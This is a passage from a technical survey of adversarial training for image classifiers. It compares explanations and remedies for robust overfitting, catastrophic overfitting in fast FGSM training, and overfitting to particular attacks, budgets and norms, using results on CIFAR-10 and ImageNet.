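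Their remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps these examples but stops the network from fitting them further. On CIFAR-10, it acts on any attacked image with a loss below 1.5. That is a broad definition of "small", since a loss of 1.5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%. There are two versions:

- Loss scaling multiplies each small loss up to 1.5. An example with a loss of 0.5 then has three times its usual effect on the weights, as if it had a larger learning rate.
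- Weight perturbation temporarily shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss on these examples, and computes their training loss at the shifted weights.

With loss scaling, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD peaked at 56.90% and ended at 56.87%, so the decline almost disappeared. Under AutoAttack, its best checkpoint scored only 28.12%, against 47.99% for ordinary PGD training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known sensitivity to attacks that rescale the network's outputs, and say they included this version only to test their explanation. The weight-perturbation version scored much higher under AutoAttack, at 50.70% for the best checkpoint and 50.32% at the end.

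The loss-scaling result makes it hard to treat a flat PGD curve as proof that a remedy works. It also does not explain why a small loss on some training images should reduce robustness on others.

### Overconfidence on the training attacks

Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, compared the network's predictions at the best and final checkpoints. At the final checkpoint, its predictions for attacked training images were concentrated on the correct class, while its predictions for attacked test images were much more spread out. The two were more alike at the best checkpoint. Zhang et al. argue that an overconfident network generates training attacks that are too clear-cut, so it never learns to handle the ambiguous ones used in testing.

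"Adversarial certainty" is the variance of the network's raw class scores (its logits) for an attacked image, averaged over images. With three classes, scores of (4, 0, 0) have a variance of 3.56, and scores of (2, 1, 0) have a variance of 0.67. Doubling every score quadruples the variance but doesn't change any of the predicted classes, so adversarial certainty can vary without any change in robustness.

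Decrease Adversarial Certainty (DAC) splits each training update into two steps. It first adjusts the weights to lower adversarial certainty, then generates new attacks against the adjusted weights and makes an ordinary adversarial training update. On a ResNet-18 tested with 20-step PGD, DAC raised the best robust accuracy from 49.23% to 52.20% and the final robust accuracy from 41.51% to 45.55%.

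Both figures improved, but the drop between them only shrank from 7.72 points to 6.65. On a larger Wide ResNet, it shrank from 8.06 to 5.91. If overconfidence were the main cause of the drop, a method that targets it should have reduced the drop more. It seems more likely that lower certainty helps robustness generally, or that DAC does not lower certainty enough.

Lowering certainty further does not always improve robust accuracy. Minxing Zhang and colleagues trained an overfitted network for one more epoch with DAC, varying the size of the certainty-reducing step. Certainty kept falling as the step size grew, but robust accuracy rose until a step size of about 1.3 and then fell. Their theorem linking lower certainty to better robustness covers only a linear classifier on synthetic data after a single gradient update.

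### Losing the features that classes share

A more recent explanation is that the network forgets features that several classes share. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) distinguishes these "cross-class" features from features that belong to one class. Wheels, for example, help a network tell cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the "truck" score for a picture of a car, which a one-hot "car" label penalises. The paper proposes that the network learns both kinds of feature at first, but that once the training loss is low, it can reduce the loss further only by relying less on the shared ones.

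To measure this, they split each class score into the contributions of the features in the network's last layer. They average these contributions over the attacked test images of each class, then compute the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities rises as the classes rely on more of the same features, and can't exceed 90 for CIFAR-10.

In the main CIFAR-10 run, the score rose until the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and fell sharply by epoch 200. It fell similarly with ℓ2 attacks, on other datasets and in a small vision transformer. Networks trained with soft labels from a teacher network kept most of their shared features.

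The effect depends on the training budget. At 2/255, robust overfitting was mild and the best and final checkpoints used shared features to about the same extent. The difference grew as the budget increased to 8/255. Beyond that, it shrank again:

| Training budget | Shared-feature score, best | Shared-feature score, final | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
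| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Wei and colleagues explain the smaller decline at large budgets by saying that the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to forget. But it also has less robust accuracy to lose. The loss is nearly the same share of the best robust accuracy at each budget, about 11% at 8/255, 12% at 12/255 and 10% at 16/255.

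They also give a small mathematical model. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another feature. All the features present in an image have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the classes' own features and w₂ to the shared ones, and training maximises the worst-case margin over the closest rival class, with a penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) on large weights. The best weights are

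w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = (μ − σ/√π − 2ε)/λ, or zero if that is negative.

The extra term σ/√π arises because the correct class must score higher than both other classes, and the smaller of two random shared features is on average σ/√π below the mean. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a budget of 0.3 gives w₁ = 0.40 and w₂ = 0.12. At a budget of 0.4, w₁ is 0.20 and w₂ is zero, so the classifier does not use the shared features. Wei and colleagues prove that the classifier would be correct under attack more often with a larger w₂, up to the size of w₁. Label smoothing raises the budget at which w₂ reaches zero.

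This shows how an adversarial loss can discourage useful features. But the model describes the ideal weights for unlimited data and has no training epochs, so it can't explain why a network would learn shared features early and drop them later. The experiments on real networks show that shared features and robustness decline together, but Wei and colleagues did not test whether a network forced to keep its shared features would stay robust. They also propose no new remedy.

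### Attacks that become harder to generalise from

Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, treat the altered images at each checkpoint as a new data distribution, which the current network and the attack program create together. They asked how hard each of these distributions is to learn, using the following experiment:

1. Run PGD training and save the network at regular checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, attack all the training and test images once and keep the results.
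3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, with no further attacks.
4. Measure its error on the altered test images from the same checkpoint.

On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, just as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. The error stayed low on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where robust overfitting did not occur. When the weight decay was changed on CIFAR-10, the error and the robust generalisation gap (the difference between robust test loss and robust training loss) rose or fell together.

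The early figure of 3.6% is surprisingly low, since ordinary networks misclassify about 4% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack program uses the correct label to alter each image, so early attacks may leave a regular pattern that reveals the label. If so, part of the later rise could come from that pattern becoming less regular.

Tian and Mao's measurements are consistent with this. They define "local dispersion" as how far apart two altered images end up when the attack starts from two random points near the same image. During training, dispersion rose while the altered images moved closer to the originals, so the changes became smaller but pointed in more varied directions. They speculate that the decision boundary becomes more crooked as the network memorises the training data.

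Tian and Mao also prove that the generalisation gap on the altered images is at most a sum of terms, one of which grows with the square root of the average dispersion. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, that it changes at a limited rate with the input, and that the real data are a slightly noisy version of some perfectly robust distribution. They describe the link with robust overfitting as a correlation and derive no remedy from it.

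### Why the inner maximum makes training less stable

Theorists have asked, more generally, how much a trained model would change if one training example were different. If it would change very little, the model can't depend much on any one example, so its loss on new data must be close to its training loss. Adversarial training makes this stability harder to guarantee, because a tiny change in the weights can cause the attack to produce a very different altered image.

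A linear classifier with one weight w shows the problem. For an input x with the correct label +1, the worst-case margin is wx − ε|w|, so its slope with respect to w drops from x + ε to x − ε as w increases through zero. Without an attack, the slope is x on both sides.

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues prove a general version. Let ℓ be the loss on a clean image and J the loss on its worst-case altered version. Suppose that moving an image by a distance r changes the gradient of ℓ with respect to the weights by at most K·r. Then for any two sets of weights,

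‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ₁) − ∇ℓ(θ₂)‖ + 2εK.

The proof replaces the altered image with the clean one at θ₁ and again at θ₂, which adds an error of at most εK each time. As θ₁ and θ₂ get closer, the clean term normally shrinks to zero, but the 2εK from the two replacements remains. In the example with one weight, K is 1 and the jump is exactly 2ε. Yinpeng Dong's group use this to explain why PGD training could not fit random labels. Training did fit them when the group started with mostly clean images and gradually shifted to attacked ones.

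Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness to random changes, apply earlier stability theory by Xiao and colleagues to adversarial training. Imagine two copies of a network whose training sets differ in one image out of n. If the loss is smooth, nearly identical copies receive nearly identical updates except when the odd image comes up, and this happens less often as n grows. If the gradient can jump by an amount η, every update can push the copies apart, however large the training set is. After T updates, the bound is

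generalisation gap ≤ 1/n + T(2a² + naη)/(b(n − 1)),

where a limits how fast the loss changes with the weights and b how fast its gradient changes, apart from the jumps. As n grows, the bound approaches aηT/b instead of zero. It also grows with T, which fits the observation that longer training does harm.

The result assumes that the network's outputs and gradients change at limited rates as the weights and inputs change, and that the learning rate at step t is at most c/t for a small constant c. A learning rate that stays at 0.1 for 100 epochs doesn't meet the second assumption. More importantly, an upper bound allows a large gap but doesn't show that one must occur. With the constants Yi Zhang and colleagues give, part of η remains even when the budget is zero, so the bound can't by itself explain why robust overfitting disappears at small budgets.

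### When overfitting is harmless

A model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that this can happen under adversarial attack in a simplified transformer with one self-attention layer followed by a fixed output layer.

Each synthetic image consists of a small number of patches. One patch contains one of two signal vectors, both of length ‖μ‖, and the signal determines the image's class. The other patches contain Gaussian noise of size σₚ at right angles to both signals. The attacker can change each patch by up to τ.

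The theorem needs many more dimensions than training images, a small learning rate and suitably small initial weights. The signal must also be strong enough for the number of training images, and τ must be small enough compared with ‖μ‖. Robust training loss then falls close to zero, while robust test error is at most

exp(−C((‖μ‖ − τ)/σₚ)²)

for some constant C. The attack in effect shortens the signal by τ. With ‖μ‖ = 10 and σₚ = 2, raising τ from 2 to 6 reduces the squared term from 16 to 4, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

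When τ is below roughly ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, the transformer learns to attend to the signal. With a larger τ, the attack cancels out what the attention layer would otherwise learn, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. Overfitting can then still be harmless, but only if the signal is stronger. When τ is larger still, the guarantee fails and test error becomes substantial.

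The labels in this model contain no noise, and that assumption matters. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study prediction with squared loss when part of the label is unpredictable, with variance σ². No model can have an average test loss below σ², so a model with a lower training loss must have fitted some of the noise. If its clean training loss is R and its output changes by at most L per unit of distance, then under attacks of size ρ,

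robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

For σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If Lρ is 0.3 instead, the lower bound is zero, so a positive gap is no longer guaranteed.

The two 2026 results are compatible because one concerns classification error on data with clean labels and the other concerns squared loss on data with noisy labels. If attacks create label noise, as Chengyu Dong's group argue, image classifiers may be closer to the noisy case. However, More and colleagues assume that the noise is in the original labels, not added by the attack. A gap between training and test loss doesn't imply that test robustness gets worse as training continues.

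### Which explanations can hold together

The one-hot and label-noise explanations are nearly the same. In both, a label that suits the clean image is too certain for the attacked one, and both predict that ambiguous images do the most harm. Overconfidence and the loss of shared features could be consequences, because a network that must become certain about ambiguous images has to increase its confidence, and it can do this by dropping features that point to two classes.

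These accounts conflict with that of Yu and colleagues, who state that small-loss data cause the decline and large-loss data do not. Tian and Mao also note the apparent contradiction. Timing may explain part of it. A hard image has a large loss at epoch 90, but if the network has memorised it by epoch 120, its loss is small by then. This would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that the most harmful examples were those whose loss became small after the learning-rate drop.

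This explanation is incomplete, because removing the large-loss examples at epoch 100 did not prevent the decline. Removing the images with low learning stability did prevent it, but Chengyu Dong and colleagues removed those images before training began, and they ranked images by their whole training history instead of by their loss at one moment. A fair comparison would remove equal numbers of images by each criterion, at the same epoch and from the same network.

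Chengyu Dong's new network overfitted to a fixed set of altered images from a frozen attack, so overfitting does not require an attack that keeps changing. A changing attack may still make overfitting worse, as the rising error measured by Tian and Mao suggests. Their measurements are also hard to reconcile with a simple label-noise explanation. If larger changes to an image create more label noise, the noise should have fallen as the changes became smaller, yet the altered images became harder to generalise from.

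Results at small perturbation budgets don't help to choose between the explanations. Those based on one-hot labels, label noise, small-loss data and shared features all predict little or no overfitting at 2/255, and this is cited as support for each.

The success of the remedies is not much more informative about why adversarially trained models memorise. The table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the best and final checkpoints.

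| Remedy | Source | PGD training alone, best → final | With the remedy, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling | Yinpeng Dong and colleagues | 47.74% → 41.84% | 50.59% → 49.62% |
| Calibrated soft labels | Chengyu Dong and colleagues | 47.35% → 41.42% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | Yu and colleagues | 47.99% → 42.08% | 28.12% → 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | Yu and colleagues | 47.99% → 42.08% | 50.70% → 50.32% |
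| DAC | Minxing Zhang and colleagues | 45.71% → 39.66% | 48.20% → 42.78% |

Temporal ensembling and the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT work about equally well, although they are based on explanations that attribute robust overfitting to opposite kinds of example. Both methods, like calibrated soft labels, make it harder for the network to drive its training loss towards zero. That may be why they work, whichever images are responsible. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines differ by more than two points between papers, about as much as the remedies improve the best checkpoint.

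## Overfitting to the training attack

A model can resist the attack used in its training and still fail against other attacks with the same budget. An extreme case is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with the one-step FGSM attack suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, saw this happen in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

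Unlike robust overfitting, this collapse happens within an epoch and also affects the training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the problem in *Fast is better than free* and saw PGD accuracy on the training data drop to 0%. Testing on new images is therefore not enough to detect it if the test attack is also FGSM.

### How a full step misses the worst case

Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is L(t) = 4t(1 − t), where t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is a perturbation that uses the full budget. The slope at the clean image is 4, so a linear estimate predicts a loss of 4 at t = 1, but the actual loss there is 0. FGSM goes straight to t = 1 and misses the maximum loss of 1 at t = 0.5, which PGD would reach in two steps of 0.25.

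FGSM training uses the loss only at t = 1. The network can reduce this loss by becoming robust, which keeps the loss low along the whole line. It can also make the loss rise along the line and then return to 0 at t = 1. Both solutions look equally good in training, but the second leaves adversarial examples halfway along the line.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with "gradient alignment", the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. If the loss is linear within the budget, gradient alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the true maximum. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

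### Label leaking

Researchers noticed symptoms of the problem several years before they named it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier with a one-step attack that pushes each image towards its least likely class. At a budget of 16/255, this raised accuracy under the same attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. Under a multi-step version, the trained network's accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

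Networks trained with FGSM also classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, which Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to choose how to change an image, and they suggested that these changes are so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise them and infer the label. The effect disappeared when they used a multi-step attack or a one-step attack that did not use the correct label.

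*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct label. For some small budgets, a step in the attack direction slightly lowered the loss. This favours an explanation based on the shape of the loss, because such a step makes an image easier to classify whether or not it reveals the label.

### Evidence for pseudo-robust shortcuts

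A very small network can also collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, using FGSM with a budget of 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

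Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, attribute the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which are patterns in a deep network's weights that defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust. In the early layers of their ResNet-18, which had collapsed during training with a budget of 16/255, the largest singular values of the weights had nearly tripled. These values measure how much a layer can amplify its input.

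They then removed weights from the first five layers:

- Removing 10% of the weights, largest first, lowered FGSM accuracy by 22 points and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%.
- Removing small weights had almost no effect on either.
- Removing random weights gradually lowered FGSM accuracy from 26% to 6%, while PGD accuracy rose slightly.

Removing large weights from the last layers had less effect. These results are good evidence that the network's resistance to FGSM depends on large weights in its early layers. They are weaker evidence that the shortcuts hide an otherwise robust network, because 2.65% is far below the roughly 30% accuracy that networks can reach at this budget when training doesn't collapse.

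### Random starts

The simplest remedy is to start the attack at a random point. Wong and colleagues change each pixel by a random amount within the budget, take an FGSM step of 1.25ε and clip the total change to the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy against PGD attacks from 0.00% to 46.06%, and training took about 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same speedup techniques reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already found that random starts prevent label leaking.

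Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work by making the training attacks more varied. Plain FGSM normally changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, and a network might overfit to those extreme changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to produce only such changes during training. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this kind of variety isn't necessary.

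They argue instead that a random start helps by making the final change shorter on average. For a step of size α, the typical change per pixel, measured as a root mean square, is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. In the example above, stopping at t = 0.89 gives a loss of 0.39 instead of 0, so the bend would have some effect on training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and early stopping. They obtained 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% they obtained with random starts, while full-size FGSM steps gave 36.35%.

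*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that random starts help a network recover after a collapse. In one experiment, training used plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed several times but recovered and stayed robust. Training with random starts alone overfitted after about 15,000 batches.

Random starts do not remove the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 PGD accuracy was again 0%. On ImageNet at 6/255, in a single run of each method, training with random starts collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM training still reached 20.6%.

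### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, directly penalises a bent loss. It adds this term to the FGSM training loss:

λ × average of [1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))],

where η is a random change within the budget and the gradients are taken with respect to the image. For a straight line, the term is zero. For L(t) = 4t(1 − t), the slope changes sign at t = 0.5, so the bracket is 0 for the first half of the line and 2 for the second half. The average penalty is λ.

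The table shows CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training method | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% / 0.02% | 73.76% / 0.00% |
| FGSM with random starts | 84.32% / 45.10% | 72.18% / 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% / 47.58% | 58.46% / 28.88% |
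| Two-step PGD | 82.15% / 48.43% | 68.65% / 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% / 50.04% | 60.28% / 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets. Its clean accuracy was lower than the collapsed networks' but close to that of ten-step PGD training. Two-step PGD training can also collapse. At 16/255, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.

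GradAlign made FGSM training about three times slower because it has to differentiate through the gradient. It also did not stop robust overfitting. Training for up to 200 epochs never led to catastrophic overfitting, but robustness on test images declined slightly when training lasted more than 30 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that catastrophic and robust overfitting are separate problems.

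### Added noise and stored starting points

N-FGSM, a method from 2022, needs much less computation. It adds stronger random noise, up to 2ε per pixel according to Lin and colleagues, and then takes an FGSM step. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) explains that N-FGSM then skips the usual projection back into the budget.

N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts help only by making the change to the image smaller. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, the typical change per pixel is about √(4/3 + 1) × ε, or 1.5ε. This is larger than the change from plain FGSM, yet N-FGSM training gives more robustness than training with ordinary random starts. The size of the change may still matter, but the point where the gradient is computed probably matters too.

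*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* introduces another approach, FGSM-PGI, which stores perturbations from earlier epochs and uses them as starting points for new attacks. Each attack takes only one step, but because it builds on previous ones, it can reach perturbed images that a single step from the clean image would miss.

### Changing the loss or the weights

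More recent methods keep a one-step attack and change what the network learns from it. Lin and colleagues try to break up shortcuts by shifting the weights during training in the direction that raises the loss. Their method, LAP, shifts layer l of an L-layer network by an amount proportional to

β × (1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^γ),

where β sets the overall size and γ controls how quickly it falls from layer to layer. With 17 layers and γ = 1, the factor is β for the first layer, 0.44β for the fifth and 0.02β for the last. LAP computes the changes to the image and the weights from the same gradient calculation, so it adds little cost. Lin and colleagues report that it prevents the collapse even at large budgets.

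You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the adversarial loss with an upper bound. If z is the vector of class scores for the clean image and z′ the vector for the attacked image, the new loss is

ℓ(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇ℓ(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

The three terms are the clean loss, an estimate of how much the attack raises it, and a penalty on any change in the scores. For example, if there are two classes, the first is correct, and the attack changes the scores from (2, 0) to (0, 1), the terms are 0.13, 0.36 and 1.25, for a total of 1.73. The ordinary adversarial loss is 1.31, so the bound penalises this change more heavily.

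You and Lee added this loss to several existing methods and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack. ELLE-A is a more recent method that, like GradAlign, encourages the loss to be locally linear.

| Training method | Original loss | Hours | Quadratic bound | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 84.32% / 43.34% | 0.86 | 71.13% / 38.48% | 1.16 |
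| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.93% / 45.75% | 3.02 | 79.75% / 47.33% | 3.27 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% / 45.17% | 0.58 | 80.76% / 47.00% | 0.70 |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% / 43.52% | 0.97 | 77.60% / 45.51% | 1.21 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% / 48.41% | 0.89 | 80.45% / 48.35% | 1.19 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.53% / 48.33% | 2.34 | 80.24% / 49.91% | 2.64 |

With its original loss, FGSM-PGI matched ten-step PGD training in well under half the time. GradAlign took longer than PGD in this comparison, so it lost its speed advantage. The timings are approximate. Ordinary training took 0.57 hours, almost the same as N-FGSM, although N-FGSM needs about twice as many passes through the network.

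The quadratic bound improved robust accuracy by about two points for GradAlign, N-FGSM and ELLE-A, but made training with random starts much worse. You and Lee attribute this to poor attacks, which lead the bound to smooth the loss in the wrong places. The bound also can't detect a bend by itself, because it only compares the clean image with the attack's endpoint. If the scores change along the way and then return to their original values, both added terms are zero.

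You and Lee saved the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images. This is a fair way to compare the best networks each method can produce, but it hides any later collapse. The results without early stopping show more clearly which methods are stable.

### Sparse attacks

The simple explanation of a bent loss does not fit every threat model. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attacks with an ℓ0 budget, which can change only a few pixels but by any amount. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels, a network trained with a 20-step attack kept 36.2% accuracy under a strong suite of sparse attacks, while one trained with a one-step attack kept 0.0%.

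The one-step network's accuracy was 77.5% on clean images, fell to 69.1% a fifth of the way from each clean image to its attacked version, and rose to 90.4% on the attacked versions. Even the lowest of these is far above the network's 0.0% accuracy under strong attacks. The one-step attack's main fault was its choice of pixels, so changing its step size could not fix the problem. Random starts and GradAlign did not solve it either.

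Zhong and colleagues propose a smoother training loss that combines soft labels with a TRADES-like trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Without the soft labels, one-step training with a TRADES-style loss reached 31.0%, compared with 61.7% for the 20-step version. They report that the combined method eliminates catastrophic overfitting and greatly narrows the gap between one-step and 20-step training.

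### Training on a distribution of attacks

Multi-step training can also overfit to particular attacks. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Yinpeng Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested several defences on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One of them, feature scattering, had 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 37.45% under an attack on the network's internal features.

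Their remedy, adversarial distributional training (ADT), replaces the single worst change to each image with a probability distribution over changes:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over p of { average of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) for δ drawn from p, plus λH(p) }.

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without this term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst change, and ADT would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. Suppose two changes give losses of 2.0 and 1.9. Always picking the first gives the highest average loss, 2.0, but zero entropy. With λ = 0.1, picking each half the time gives 1.95 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 2.02, so the attacker does better by using both.

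The basic version learns a separate mean and spread for every pixel of every image. It draws five samples at each of seven attack steps, so it is about five times slower than PGD training. Two faster versions use a second network to generate the distributions. In the table's "all attacks" column, an image is counted as robust only if the classifier withstands every white-box attack tested.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Feature attack | All attacks |
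|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.80% | 79.86% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 77.40% | 70.85% | 37.45% | 37.40% |
| PGD | 86.91% | 58.30% | 50.03% | 50.46% | 48.26% |
| ADT, basic version | 86.89% | 60.41% | 52.18% | 52.38% | 50.56% |
| ADT, most flexible generator | 88.00% | 64.89% | 52.28% | 51.89% | 49.81% |

ADT improved accuracy against all attacks by about two points over PGD training, without reducing clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was still below the 94.81% of an ordinary network, as is usual with adversarial training.

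Some of this gain may have come from a weak baseline. When Yinpeng Dong and colleagues used the early-stopping settings of Rice and colleagues, PGD training reached 54.20% under 100-step PGD and basic ADT reached 55.01%. The difference was 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 in the main experiment. PGD training also showed no sign of overfitting to PGD in the table, since its accuracy was about the same under the feature attack. ADT therefore looks like a modest improvement to robustness in general that requires a lot of computation. Dong and colleagues designed it for new attacks within the same threat model and make no claim about larger budgets or other norms.

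### Overfitting to the budget

A single robust accuracy figure doesn't measure robustness to perturbations just larger than those used in training. In their ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with a fixed perturbation size ε became robust only to that value. They recommended drawing a different ε for each training image, and got their best results by drawing values between 0 and 16, with smaller values more likely.

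Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend plotting a robustness curve. For every size r, the curve gives

R(r) = the share of inputs that some change of size r or less causes the model to get wrong.

At r = 0, robust error equals the clean error. Its slope at each r shows how many inputs have their nearest adversarial example at that distance. Suppose 2% of inputs become vulnerable as r rises from 0.08 to 0.10, and another 30% as it rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Robust error at 0.10 might look excellent, even though a slightly larger perturbation would defeat the model on almost a third of the inputs.

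Risse and colleagues found that the curve changed slope near the training budget of 0.1 for networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The training method combined adversarial training with a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. They suggest that the boundaries may have ended up just beyond the training budget, but describe this only as a possible sign of overfitting. They do not report a similar change for CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. The measured curve is only a lower bound on the true one, and a change in how well the attack works could affect its shape.

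The choice of budget can reverse a comparison between methods. This table gives robust error on CIFAR-10 for small convolutional networks with different kinds of training:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | PGD training | Training on a provable bound | PGD training with boundary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% |

PGD training was the best of the three at a budget of 1/255 and the worst at the larger budgets. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported only one budget.

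### Training on several norms

Networks trained against ℓ∞ changes often fail against changes measured in other norms. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) on a 0–1 pixel scale. The network's robust error was 62.7% under ℓ∞ attacks at that budget, but 98.4% under both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

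The direct remedy is to include several norms in training:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over p ∈ {∞, 2, 1} of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Maini and colleagues trained a network against attacks in all three norms. Stutz and colleagues tested it with an ℓ2 budget four times as large as in training and an ℓ1 budget twice as large, and its robust error was 88.5% under ℓ2 attacks and 68.6% under ℓ1 attacks. Training against a norm therefore gives limited protection against larger changes in the same norm.

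The network's clean error was 18.4%, about ten points higher than that of an ordinary network. Stutz and colleagues' own networks had clean errors of 16.6% when half the images in each training batch were attacked and 19.4% when all were. The architectures differ, but most of the increase in error seems to come from adversarial training, not from the additional norms.

Training on more norms does not always improve robustness to each of them. Risse and colleagues compared a network trained with a method designed for all ℓp norms to one trained only against ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ∞ network had the better robustness curve for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. The training methods were not identical, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the norms.

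### Confidence-calibrated training

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) rejects suspicious inputs. Stutz and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training overfits because it demands a confident answer everywhere within the budget, and that there is no sensible way to extend such confidence beyond it. CCAT instead trains the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. The target label for an attacked image is

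λ(δ) × (correct one-hot label) + (1 − λ(δ)) × (equal probability for every class),

with λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ and ρ = 10. With ten classes, a change of one-tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target probability of 0.41 for the correct class. At half the budget, λ is only 0.001, so the target is almost uniform. Half of each batch consists of clean images with their normal labels, and the training attack looks for changes that make the network confident in a wrong class.

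At test time, the system rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with every network's threshold set this way. Robust error here counts only wrong answers that the system does not reject, while clean error is measured before rejection.

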